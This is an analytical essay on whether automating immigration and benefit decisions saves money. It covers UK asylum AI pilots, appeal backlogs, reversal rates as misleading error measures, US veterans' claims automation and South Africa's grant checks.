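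## Do faster immigration decisions save money or move the queue to the tribunals?

In December 2022 the UK government promised to clear its older asylum claims within a year. The Home Office, which decides these claims, made more than four times as many first decisions in 2023 as in 2022, including nearly 76,000 in the second half of 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025). It hired quickly, shortened interviews and let caseworkers grant clearly well-supported claims without an interview. The drive shows what happens to costs when a government speeds up one stage of a process but not the next. It was not an AI project, but the Home Office has since given caseworkers two AI tools to speed up the same decisions.

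### Where the asylum queue went

Most people refused asylum can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the Home Office. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026). In 2024–25 the tribunal received about 61,000 appeals, a wider count that includes human rights cases. By March 2025 it had 73,000 open appeals, which the National Audit Office put at almost five times the 2019–20 caseload.

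The appeal queue has grown by almost as much as the queue for first decisions has shrunk. Claims waiting for a first decision fell by about 48,000, from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to below 50,000 in November 2025. The number of people waiting for an appeal decision rose by 43,000, from 27,000 in April 2024 to around 70,000, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Public Accounts Committee warns asylum system is failing to cope*. The dates don't quite match, and many of the people are different, since about 100,600 more claimed asylum in 2025 alone. But an evaluation that counted only first decisions would show the backlog halving and miss the rise in appeals.

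Appeals now take about 60 weeks, and while claimants wait, the Home Office houses and supports those who would otherwise be destitute. In 2024–25 it spent £442 million on intake and casework and nearly eight times as much, £3.4 billion, on accommodation and support. Appeals cost about £102 million, which includes some non-asylum appeals.

A faster decision saves much of that money only if it ends the wait. Home Office support stops soon after a person is granted asylum but continues if a refused person appeals, and about 68 per cent of refused people appealed in 2024–25. In a statement reproduced in nen.press' *Billions squandered on asylum accommodation by Home Office mismanagement*, the government acknowledged that, with first decisions now faster, appeal delays had become the biggest cause of pressure on asylum accommodation.

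The 2023 drive probably saved some money. Spending on asylum support, including support for unaccompanied children, fell from £4.7 billion in 2023–24 to £4.0 billion in 2024–25, and quicker grants may explain part of the fall. But those grants also shifted some costs to local councils. People granted asylum had 28 days to leave Home Office accommodation, and many more of them asked councils for help because they were homeless. The decisions that led to these spillover costs may have been entirely correct. Nobody can estimate the costs reliably, because councils could not calculate what they spend per asylum seeker.

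Faster refusals also save little money if the government cannot remove the person. The National Audit Office followed 5,000 people who had claimed asylum in January 2023. By September 2025, 35 per cent had received protection and about 9 per cent had been removed from the UK. Another 41 per cent had open claims that nobody was working on, often because their home country would not take them back or they had no identity documents. About 14 per cent were waiting for an appeal decision.

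The rush also created work inside the Home Office. It hired more than 800 decision-makers in the first nine months of 2023 without testing them for the required skills, and the auditors linked this to worse decisions and more work for the tribunal. It also set a two-hour target for interviews. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7 per cent of completed interviews needed a follow-up, compared with the 2.1 per cent inspectors found in 2021, when there was no time limit. If a follow-up also takes two hours, that increase adds about 19 minutes to the average case. The Home Office replied that interviews averaged two hours and one minute, and that since November 2024 it had allowed up to three hours where necessary.

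During the 2023 drive, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, warned that people might move from a Home Office backlog to one elsewhere. The Electronic Immigration Network quotes the committee's complaint that the Home Office would not set out the effects on courts and councils in a proper business case until 2024, after the deadline for clearing the claims. The committee's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2026), published in June, found "a recurring pattern" of delays shifting from one part of the system to another. *Asylum system lacks 'clear end-to-end leadership', MPs warn* (Markson, 2026) reported that departments still had no shared outcomes for weighing casework against appeals or accommodation.

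### What the Home Office tested in its AI pilots

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Both use OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group is a digital rights organisation that wants the government to suspend both tools.

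The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared staff who used each tool with staff who did not:

| | Summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each round | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
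| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summariser saved an average of 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, so reviewing a transcript must have taken about 72 minutes without it. Staff logged their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available, not because they were typical. Both choices are reasonable for a small pilot, but they make the averages uncertain. Some users said the summariser saved them hardly any time because it did not show where in the transcript each fact came from.

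Technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed a check they would not get in normal use. The 23-minute saving also counts only the decision-maker's time. If a specialist took 23 minutes to compare each summary with a 50-page transcript, the Home Office saved no time overall.

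Without such checks, catching errors in the summary depends on the caseworker. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's answer to Parliament, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. They can do this and still save time, for example by using the summary to refresh their memory of an interview they conducted weeks earlier. But the more time they save by reading less of the transcript, the less likely they are to notice a missing fact. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check a summary against the original.

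### How the pilots judged the quality of decisions

The Home Office found no sign that either tool made decisions better or worse in a sample of cases assessed with Calibre, its internal system for recording quality checks. A decision passes if it has only minor errors, so one with a significant error fails even if the checker thinks the outcome was probably right. Similar shares of decisions passed with and without each tool, and no checker blamed the summariser for a failure.

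Calibre scores are an unreliable measure. For the 12 months to October 2025, the Home Office calculated that 62 per cent of decisions had passed, while the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration got 54 per cent and could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers reviewed how specialists had assessed decisions and gave a satisfactory score in only 38 per cent of those reviews.

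The pilots were also too small to detect a modest rise in errors. In the inspector's Calibre data, about 6 per cent of decisions fell into the lowest category, mostly because the outcome was probably wrong. If that was the true rate in the summariser pilot, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to about 5 percentage points between the two groups, even if perfect checkers had examined all 429 logged cases. An extra 20 or 30 wrong decisions per 1,000 could therefore have gone unnoticed. The Home Office actually checked only a sample, and its published evaluation does not give the sample's size.

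The evaluation did not follow the cases to appeal either. The pilots ended in December 2024 and the evaluation came out the following April, when few appeals would have finished. A later follow-up would also have been difficult, because the Home Office's new case management system could not supply appeal outcomes to the offices that made the decisions. In 2024 a Home Office team reviewed a limited number of refusals before they reached a tribunal. Of those it withdrew, 74 per cent were wrong or partly flawed. The pilots needed this sort of evidence, although the figure covers only refusals that the team had already decided not to defend.

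Appeals would still have missed mistakes in the claimant's favour, because nobody appeals against being granted asylum. In 2025 a Home Office team sampled 47 grants and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support the decision. The exercise was small and unrelated to the AI tools, but a proper evaluation would need to look for wrong grants as well as wrong refusals.

The Home Office itself called the pilots small, recommended a full evaluation after deployment, and said that judging value for money would require a larger sample and the full cost of deployment. Norris told Parliament that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. But when he was asked about error rates in April 2026, about 16 months after the pilots had ended, he could offer only the pilot figures. One was that 23 per cent of users, or about six of the 26 who answered the survey, were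 not fully confident in the summaries.

### Evidence since the tools went live

The Home Office rolled out the search tool to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. That month the borders inspector surveyed 252 of them. Of the 137 who rated the effect of AI tools on their productivity, 40 per cent thought it was positive and 28 per cent disagreed. The question covered every AI tool they had used, including ChatGPT and Copilot, which some staff had used improperly for decision letters and interviews. More people would probably have noticed the 37-minute saving if it were typical, though the survey doesn't disprove it.

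The summariser went live on 27 April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists checked 203 of its summaries between April and July, and 45 (22 per cent) failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 17 and 28 per cent, well above the pilot's 9 per cent. But the Home Office has not explained what counts as a failure, so it may have used a stricter test than in the pilot. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of 56 summaries failed at a second stage. That stage can't simply have been a recheck of the 45 failures, because it covered 56 summaries.

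The 203 summaries were about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000 cases, although a random sample of that size would still be informative. Whether the faulty summaries changed any decisions matters more. If 22 per cent of 70,000 summaries were faulty, about 15,000 case files contained one, but caseworkers who read the transcripts properly could have caught every mistake. The Home Office could test this by deciding the 45 cases with faulty summaries again, without the summaries, and comparing the results.

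There is even less evidence about the search tool. In April Norris said specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped.

The Open Rights Group also found that the average number of decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. These figures give no support to the idea that the minutes saved by the tools have led to faster decisions. They do not show that the tools slowed decisions either, since staffing, policy and the mix of cases can all change in a year.

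No published evidence shows that either tool has caused wrongful refusals. The Open Rights Group argues that errors may add to court backlogs, but has no data showing that they have. The tools could also create legal costs even if they changed no outcomes. Claimants are not told that the Home Office has used AI and cannot correct the summary of their own interview. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that, according to a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, this may be unlawful and claimants could challenge decisions because of it.

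A Home Office spokesperson said the tools only help trained caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) adds that the borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

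### How many wrongful refusals would cancel the time saved?

We can work out how many errors would cancel the savings without knowing whether the tools cause any. At £25 an hour for staff time, 23 minutes is worth about £9.60 and 37 minutes about £15.40. If the two savings can be added together, the tools save £25 per case, or £25,000 per 1,000 cases, before the cost of running them.

The cost of a wrongful refusal depends on whose spending is counted. The Home Office spent about £22 million on its own appeal work in 2024–25, or about £360 for each of the 61,000 appeals received. Adding the tribunal's running costs, its overheads and legal aid brings the total to about £176 million, or £2,900 per appeal. These are rough averages, because the tribunal also hears other immigration cases and did not finish every appeal it received. As a check, Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026)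 reports that £29 million paid for 6,400 extra sitting days, or about £4,500 a day. If a judge hears two appeals a day, each costs about £2,300 in tribunal time alone.

Support costs far more. Home Office statistics show about 107,000 people receiving asylum support in March 2025. Spending of £3.4 billion on that number comes to roughly £610 per person per week, or £36,700 over a 60-week appeal. The break-even number of extra wrongful refusals per 1,000 cases is

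(1,000 × value of time saved per case) ÷ (share who appeal × cost per appeal)

With 68 per cent appealing, this gives:

| Costs counted | Average cost per wrongful refusal | Summariser | Policy search | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office's own appeal work | £245 | 39 | 63 | 102 |
| All public spending on appeals | £1,960 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Appeals and 60 weeks of support | £26,900 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

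If the Home Office counts only its own appeal work, the tools could cause 102 extra wrongful refusals per 1,000 cases before the savings disappeared. If it also counts tribunal and support costs, one extra wrongful refusal per 1,000 cases is enough to wipe out the savings. The pilots could not have detected an increase anywhere near that small.

The last row assumes that everyone who appeals receives support and that all of it is an extra cost. But some claimants live with friends or family, and some of those granted asylum would have needed benefits or council housing instead. Halving the support cost to allow for this raises the break-even number for both tools to about 1.7. None of these figures includes the harm to a refugee who is sent back to danger or spends another year unable to work.

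Most of the extra cost in the last row falls on the Home Office, unlike the tribunal costs in Marian's case. The department pays for the caseworkers and the accommodation, so it could include both in an evaluation without asking another ministry for data.

By the same arithmetic, the tools could also save money on appeals if better access to country information led to fewer wrongful refusals. Preventing one per 1,000 cases would be worth slightly more than all the staff time saved. Staff time may also be worth more than £25 an hour if people are waiting because there are too few caseworkers. Suppose the tools brought forward 1,000 decisions by a week and half of them were grants. Support would end a week earlier for 500 people, saving about £305,000, enough to cover the cost of 11 wrongful refusals. To claim this benefit, the Home Office would have to show that decisions had come sooner.

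### English tests and the ten-year ban

The effect of the asylum tools on the courts is unknown, but two other uses of automation in immigration clearly gave judges more work. In each, an agency acted on thousands of computer matches and left much of the checking to the courts.

In 2014 a BBC investigation exposed organised cheating at London centres offering TOEIC, an English test that the Home Office accepted for student visas. ETS, the American company behind the test, then used voice recognition software to look for people who had taken the speaking test for several candidates. Trained listeners checked the matches. ETS reviewed about 58,000 tests taken in the UK, and classed 58 per cent as invalid and 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with invalid results. The National Audit Office found in 2019 that the Home Office had not obtained an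 expert opinion on the voice evidence before it started cancelling visas.

Many of the students could appeal only after leaving the UK, so some asked judges to review the legality of the decision instead. In 2017 the Court of Appeal held that an appeal from abroad was inadequate if the student needed to give evidence in person. By 2019 people accused of cheating had brought about 12,500 appeals and won about 3,600. They won some of these on grounds unrelated to cheating, such as their right to family life, so the figure does not show how many were innocent.

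The matches may have been mostly right. A forensic speech expert estimated that well under 1 per cent were false once listeners had checked them, and in 2022 a senior tribunal judged the evidence strong enough to require an answer from each student. But 1 per cent of the invalid results would still be about 340 people. Some students also argued that the recording ETS held was someone else's, a mistake that even perfect voice recognition would not reveal. The courts had to hear from both honest students and cheats to tell them apart.

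A finding of deception could also bring a re-entry ban. UK immigration rules generally provide for refusing the person's applications for ten years, much longer than the two-year tax credit ban. The re-entry ban can deprive a wrongly accused student of a degree as well as the fees already paid.

### American student records in spring 2025

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) keeps a record of every foreign student in a database called SEVIS. In spring 2025 officials compared about 1.3 million names with a national police index and found about 6,400 matches. The index includes arrests that never led to a conviction, and many of the matched students had only minor offences or dismissed charges. According to the Associated Press, one official who received a spreadsheet of 734 names replied within a day with an instruction to terminate all of their records. ICE ended more than 4,700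 student records, leaving students unsure whether they could lawfully stay, study or work.

Students filed more than 100 lawsuits within weeks, and judges in more than 50 of them ordered the government to restore records temporarily. On 25 April government lawyers said ICE would reinstate the records while it wrote a new policy.

Officials told a court that 10 to 20 staff had done the matching in a few weeks. If 15 people had worked on it full-time for three weeks, that would be 1,800 hours. If each of 100 lawsuits took the lawyers on each side 40 hours, that would be 8,000 hours, not counting time spent by judges, universities or students. Staff could have avoided much of this by spending a few more hours reading the police records before ending anybody's status.

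The court orders stopped the policy far sooner than the English test appeals had helped students in the UK. But reinstating a SEVIS record did not restore a visa that the State Department had separately revoked. Some students could therefore go back to class but could not be sure of getting back into the country if they left.

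## Can appeals show how often a system is wrong?

The reversal rate, or the share of appeals that succeed, does not show how often a system is wrong, because appeals cover a small and unusual group of cases. Mass lawsuits exposed the American students' cases within weeks, but most wrong decisions come to light through individual appeals or not at all. Agencies and their critics therefore often treat the reversal rate as an error rate. Without good grounds, an agency that wins most of its appeals calls its decisions accurate, and a campaigner who sees 65 per cent of disability appeals succeed concludes that two-thirds of refusals are wrong.

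### What moves a reversal rate

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 2,400 of the refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 600 of the people it wrongly refused, or a quarter, and from 400 of the 7,600 it rightly refused, or one in 19. A tribunal that never makes a mistake will overturn 600 of these 1,000 decisions. The reversal rate is therefore 60 per cent, two and a half times the true error rate of 24 per cent.

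The reversal rate can change even if the agency makes the same mistakes. Suppose a charity opens an advice line and half of the wrongly refused people appeal. The tribunal overturns 1,200 of 1,600 decisions, and the reversal rate rises to 75 per cent. Suppose instead that there is no advice line, but the agency reads the appeal papers and concedes 300 cases it expects to lose. If its figures cover only the appeals that a tribunal decided, it loses 300 of 700, or 43 per cent.

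Let R be the reversal rate and e the error rate. Let w be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and r the share of rightly refused people who do. If the tribunal is always right, then

R ÷ (1 − R) = [e ÷ (1 − e)] × [w ÷ r]

In the original example, the right-hand side is (0.24 ÷ 0.76) × (0.25 ÷ 0.0526), or 1.5, which matches 60 wins for every 40 losses. The agency knows R but not w or r, so it can't solve for e. Trends are no easier to interpret, because a falling reversal rate could mean that decisions have improved or that legal aid cuts have discouraged people with good cases.

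New evidence also makes successful appeals harder to interpret. If a claimant wins because she brings a hospital letter to the hearing, the agency might have prevented the wrongful denial by asking the hospital for the letter, but not by training the official better. If another claimant's illness got worse during a year's wait, and the tribunal grants the benefit because of his condition on the day of the hearing, the original refusal may have been right. An agency can tell these cases apart only if tribunals record why they changed each decision.

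Tribunals make mistakes too. In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, a study of US disability benefits, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) note that the rate at which reviewers send decisions back partly reflects differences between the reviewers. Such mistakes can be hard to see in the overall reversal rate. If the tribunal in the example gets one case in ten wrong in each direction, it overturns 540 of the 600 wrongful denials and 40 of the 400 correct ones. That gives 100 people the wrong result, but the reversal rate is 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent it would be if the tribunal made no mistakes.

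### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome used to train or evaluate a model, and labels are selective when only some cases have them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether a customer repays only if it makes the loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including child welfare and financial auditing.

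According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on outcomes with these gaps estimates how likely something is among the people human decision-makers had already picked out, not among people in general.

In benefit cases, the label is a tribunal's ruling, and the claimant largely decides whether there will be one. People rarely appeal against being paid, so wrongful payments hardly ever get a label. The ruling is also only a proxy for whether the person was entitled to the benefit. Appeals therefore have both selective labels and a gap between the recorded outcome and the real one, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats as separate problems.

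Statisticians can sometimes fill the gaps by giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out what this requires. It writes the observed label as Y = Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 if not. To get a single estimate, it makes two assumptions:

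- **Conditional missingness at random.** Among people who look the same in the records, those with labels don't differ systematically from those without.
- **Strict overlap.** Every kind of person has a real chance of getting a label.

Appeals are likely to violate both assumptions. A claimant may appeal because she knows how far she can walk, even if her file looks the same as her neighbour's. Somebody whose refusal letter went to an old address has almost no chance of appealing in time. If the assumptions fail, the paper can give only a range of possible values for some of the measures it studies.

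### From a range of 90 points to one of seven

The same approach gives an honest range for benefit refusals. A real evaluator would not know that 2,400 refusals were wrong. She would know only that the agency refused 10,000 claims, that 1,000 people appealed and that the tribunal overturned 600 decisions. If she takes the appeal results as correct, she has 600 known errors, 400 refusals known to be right and 9,000 about which she knows nothing. The error rate is lowest if all 9,000 were right and highest if all were wrong:

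lowest: (600 + 0) ÷ 10,000 = 6 per cent

highest: (600 + 9,000) ÷ 10,000 = 96 per cent

The range is 90 percentage points wide because 90 per cent of people did not appeal. A better tribunal would not narrow it, and if three times as many people appealed, the range would still be 70 points wide.

A re-decision audit narrows it much faster. Suppose qualified staff draw 400 of the 9,000 unappealed refusals at random, decide them afresh and find that 80 were wrong. Then:

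share wrong in the sample: 80 ÷ 400 = 20 per cent

estimated errors among unappealed refusals: 0.20 × 9,000 = 1,800

estimated errors in all: 1,800 + 600 = 2,400

estimated error rate: 2,400 ÷ 10,000 = 24 per cent

Another random sample would have produced a slightly different number. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

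The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.9 points. This applies only to the unappealed refusals, which are nine-tenths of all refusals, so the margin on the overall rate is 0.9 × 3.9, or about 3.5 points. The evaluator can report that the error rate is about 24 per cent, and probably between 20.5 and 27.5 per cent.

Even a very small audit would help a lot. The table assumes that a fifth of the sampled refusals turn out to be wrong:

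| Refusals audited | Margin on the overall error rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6% to 96% |
| 50 | 10 points | 14% to 34% |
| 100 | 7 points | 17% to 31% |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 20.5% to 27.5% |
| 1,600 | 1.8 points | 22% to 26% |

Deciding 400 cases again would cost about £33,000, at £82 each, the average cost of a PIP reconsideration. A proper audit would probably cost several times that. Rereading the file would not expose a mistake like the one in Marian's case, so the auditors would have to contact people and collect the missing evidence, ideally without knowing what the agency had decided.

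Some people won't answer the auditors either. Suppose the auditors settle 360 of the 400 cases, find 72 wrong and never reach the other 40 people. The number of wrong refusals in the sample is between 72 and 112, which puts the overall error rate between about 22 and 31 per cent before allowing for chance. Tracing those 40 people could be more useful than sampling another 400. Having two auditors decide some of the cases separately also helps, because frequent disagreement would mean that part of the measured error rate is a difference of opinion.

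### The Board that scored itself at 92 per cent

Checking a random sample of decisions, as many agencies already do, is not enough if the checkers look for the wrong thing. The Board of Veterans' Appeals is an example. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability compensation to people harmed by military service. A veteran who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Board, which is part of VA, and then to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent.

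For more than a decade the Board of Veterans' Appeals told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that in the 2022 fiscal year the Board's reviewers checked 1,779 draft decisions under the newer of its two appeal procedures and found errors in 144, an accuracy rate of 91.9 per cent. Yet between 2019 and 2022 the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80 per cent of the cases veterans brought to it.

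These two figures can both be right. If one veteran in ten went to court and the court returned 80 per cent of those cases, it would return 8 per cent of all the Board's decisions, almost exactly the error rate the reviewers found. The court also applies a different test. The Board's reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable", much as the Home Office's checkers pass asylum decisions with minor errors. The court can return a case because the Board did not explain its decision properly, and about three-quarters of the recorded reasons were of this kind. In many cases the two sides agreed to the return without a judge looking at the dispute. A returned case may also end in another refusal, so the 80 per cent doesn't show how many veterans should have been paid.

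Returned cases still create considerable work for the Board. In 2022, when it was deciding around 100,000 cases a year, almost 14 per cent of its workload consisted of cases it had already decided once and the court had sent back.

Decisions that passed the Board's check provide better evidence against the accuracy rate. Stanford News reports that when reviewers found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time.

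### What happened when chance decided who got a review

The Board's review was also meant to prevent errors. Staff attorneys read the selected drafts before the Board issued them, and if they found a legal error they wrote to the judge so that it could be corrected. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, realised that the Board had unintentionally set up an experiment by picking 5 to 10 per cent of drafts for review at random for nearly 15 years. Apart from the review, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike on average, including in how sick the veterans were and how careful the judges were. If the review worked, a smaller share of the reviewed cases should have gone to court, and the court should have returned a smaller share of them.

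The researchers compared nearly 600,000 cases and found no appreciable effect on either. Too little data is unlikely to explain this result. Five per cent of the cases, or about 30,000, were reviewed, and with that many, chance would rarely move an appeal rate of, say, 10 per cent by more than about a third of a percentage point.

The comparison can't rule out every benefit. Judges did not know which drafts the reviewers would read, so the possibility of a review might have made them more careful with all their cases, which would improve both groups equally and leave no difference to find. But the court was returning so many decisions that any such effect can't have been large enough to solve the problem.

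Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design. The same team was supposed to find errors and produce a good accuracy rate, and each error it found lowered the rate. David Ames, one of the researchers, who had run the Board's quality review office, told Stanford News that some of its most talented attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress. *When the VA Misrepresents Performance, Veterans Suffer* (Ho, 2019) describes how the Board raised its output by 62 per cent, from 52,661 cases in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018. The Board continued to report 94 per cent accuracy during that increase.

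An accuracy rate can also be too low. *Veterans' Benefits*, a 2002 GAO report, said that the Board was understating its accuracy because it counted formatting mistakes that would never lead a court to return a case. Two decades later, GAO's complaints were mostly about record-keeping. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined, and one official calculated the rate with nobody checking the result. Judges could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether they followed it. GAO reports that the Board wrote procedures for the calculation in December 2024 and now calls the result a "quality assurance rate". GAO also recommended that the Board study whether different judges decide similar cases in the same way, but the Board disagreed.

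### Is automation causing more errors in veterans' claims?

VA now uses software for much of the work before a first decision. Its Automated Decision Support tool collects medical records and other evidence and organises them for the employee who decides the claim. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at VA, told The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, that gathering and making sense of evidence had taken up about 86 per cent of the time a claim was pending.

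VA employees say the tool makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to wrongful denials (Hogan, 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*). Representative Nikki Budzinski had also told a hearing in July that some staff were getting incorrect information from VA's claims software (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

The department had answered similar concerns in Congress earlier in the year. U.S. Medicine reports that Robert Orifici, a senior technology official, said "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". According to Government Executive (2026), VA also said that its AI cannot deny a claim, that the department updates the tool every six to eight weeks, and that staff can look up anything the tool has missed.

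This reply establishes who is responsible for a decision, but a bad summary can still mislead an employee. The VA inspector general's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an early version of the software that summarised evidence for high blood pressure claims. In two batches of 30 summaries, 37 and 57 per cent were deficient, and more than a quarter of the 60 claims ended in a wrong decision. Each summary carried a note that the system did not check every source and that the employee remained responsible. The note evidently did not prevent the mistakes, although we can't tell from the review how many the same employees would have made without the software.

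The recent figures for the whole system point in different directions:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by VA's own checks | 91.6% in 2024 | 94.02% in April 2026 | CCK Law; MeriTalk |
| Pending higher-level reviews | January 2025 | Twice as many by August 2026 | Katz |
| Higher-level reviews that succeed | 14.5% in 2019 | 24.2% in 2025 | CCK Law |
| Supplemental claims | 50,102 in 2019 | 685,669 in 2025 | CCK Law |

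In a higher-level review, a more senior employee re-examines the same evidence. A supplemental claim lets the veteran add new evidence, and about half of these claims succeed at least in part, according to CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans. Veterans choose their route, and those with new evidence naturally choose the one that accepts it, so the gap between 24 per cent and about half is not a reliable measure of what new evidence adds. The growth since 2019 is exaggerated because both routes opened partway through that year.

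Accuracy has risen by VA's own measure, and MeriTalk reports that the department credits automation with making processing faster and more efficient. CCK Law warns that such figures usually come from internal checks. The War Horse reports that VA counts each medical issue in a claim separately to get its 94 per cent figure, and that only about 84 per cent of whole claims are free of errors. The two figures are consistent if the typical claim contains about three issues, since 0.94³ is 0.83. VA has missed its 98 per cent target for individual issues for more than a decade.

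*The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that pending reviews doubled. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that the error rate rose, because pending reviews could also double if VA made twice as many decisions of the same quality or if reviewers worked more slowly. Staff at the Board told Katz they were seeing egregious errors, and his article describes quotas, mandatory overtime and pressure on staff as well as automation. One veteran's refusal letter discussed medical problems he had never had. He suspected that somebody had pasted in text from another case, which a hurried employee could do without automation.

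People made hasty decisions before the recent complaints. VA OIG (2025) found that one senior employee in Philadelphia had authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, spending 4.7 minutes on each, while similar staff elsewhere averaged about 21 minutes. At 21 minutes each, the same claims would have taken roughly 30,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work. This employee alone contributed over 35 per cent of the office's annual target for completed claims, so managers had little reason to slow the employee down.

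The timing doesn't isolate the tool's effect either. VA first piloted it in 2021, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce*, and a 2022 law then brought in millions of claims about toxic exposure. The figures in the table don't separate claims that went through the tool from those that didn't, so the tool could be causing many errors, or it could be preventing some while overworked staff make more. The employees' accounts are a good reason to collect data comparing the two groups of claims, but they can't replace that data.

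### The errors that nobody appeals

VA has automated more of the process for some benefits that go to families of veterans who died from service-related conditions. The software reads documents such as death certificates, applies fixed rules and can process and grant a claim from start to finish. This doesn't contradict Orifici's assurance, which covered disability claims.

The inspector general estimated that about 8,000 of 8,100 automated decisions or letters were deficient. Most of the problems were things like incomplete summaries of the evidence, wrong formatting or letters that left out findings in the family's favour, so the estimate doesn't mean that 8,000 results were wrong. Weston (2026), in *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, nevertheless reported it as a near-total failure. At least 2 per cent of the decisions, or about 160, contained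 legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The deficient letters still matter because a family needs to know what VA has accepted before it can decide whether to ask for more.

VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) used a stratified random sample, dividing the cases into groups and sampling each one. VA's own quality staff agreed with the errors the auditors found. This method is close to a re-decision audit, and it uncovered wrongful payments that appeals would have missed. The auditors also found that VA checked automated claims less rigorously than claims handled by staff. VA agreed to act but objected to any suggestion that both types of claim should have identical checklists, which the auditors said they had not proposed.

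Staff make this kind of error too. *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reports that VA made at least one mistake in each of 17,900 disability cases involving painful scars in the year to May 2025, and overpaid veterans as a result. An evaluation based on appeals would miss almost all of these cases, so a system that overpaid people would look better than one that made the same number of errors but split them between overpayments and underpayments.

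### South Africa's 99 per cent rejection rate

Appeals can also miss wrongful denials even when the people affected appeal. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no other means of support. Regulations from April 2022 made applications online-only and relied on automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. In many cases, the regulations treated the results of these checks as final (legal scholar Mark Gaffley, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, Wits University, 2026).

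The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were in the grant's target group, but the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rands. The regulations also set the rules on who qualified, so the fall doesn't measure the number of mistakes. The checks could still lead to mistakes, because they could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money that the applicant was holding for somebody else.

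Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations in court. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports their claims that the databases wrongly excluded people 33 per cent of the time and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. Using the reversal rate as an error rate would therefore put the system's errors at 1 per cent, far below the 33 per cent the organisations claimed.

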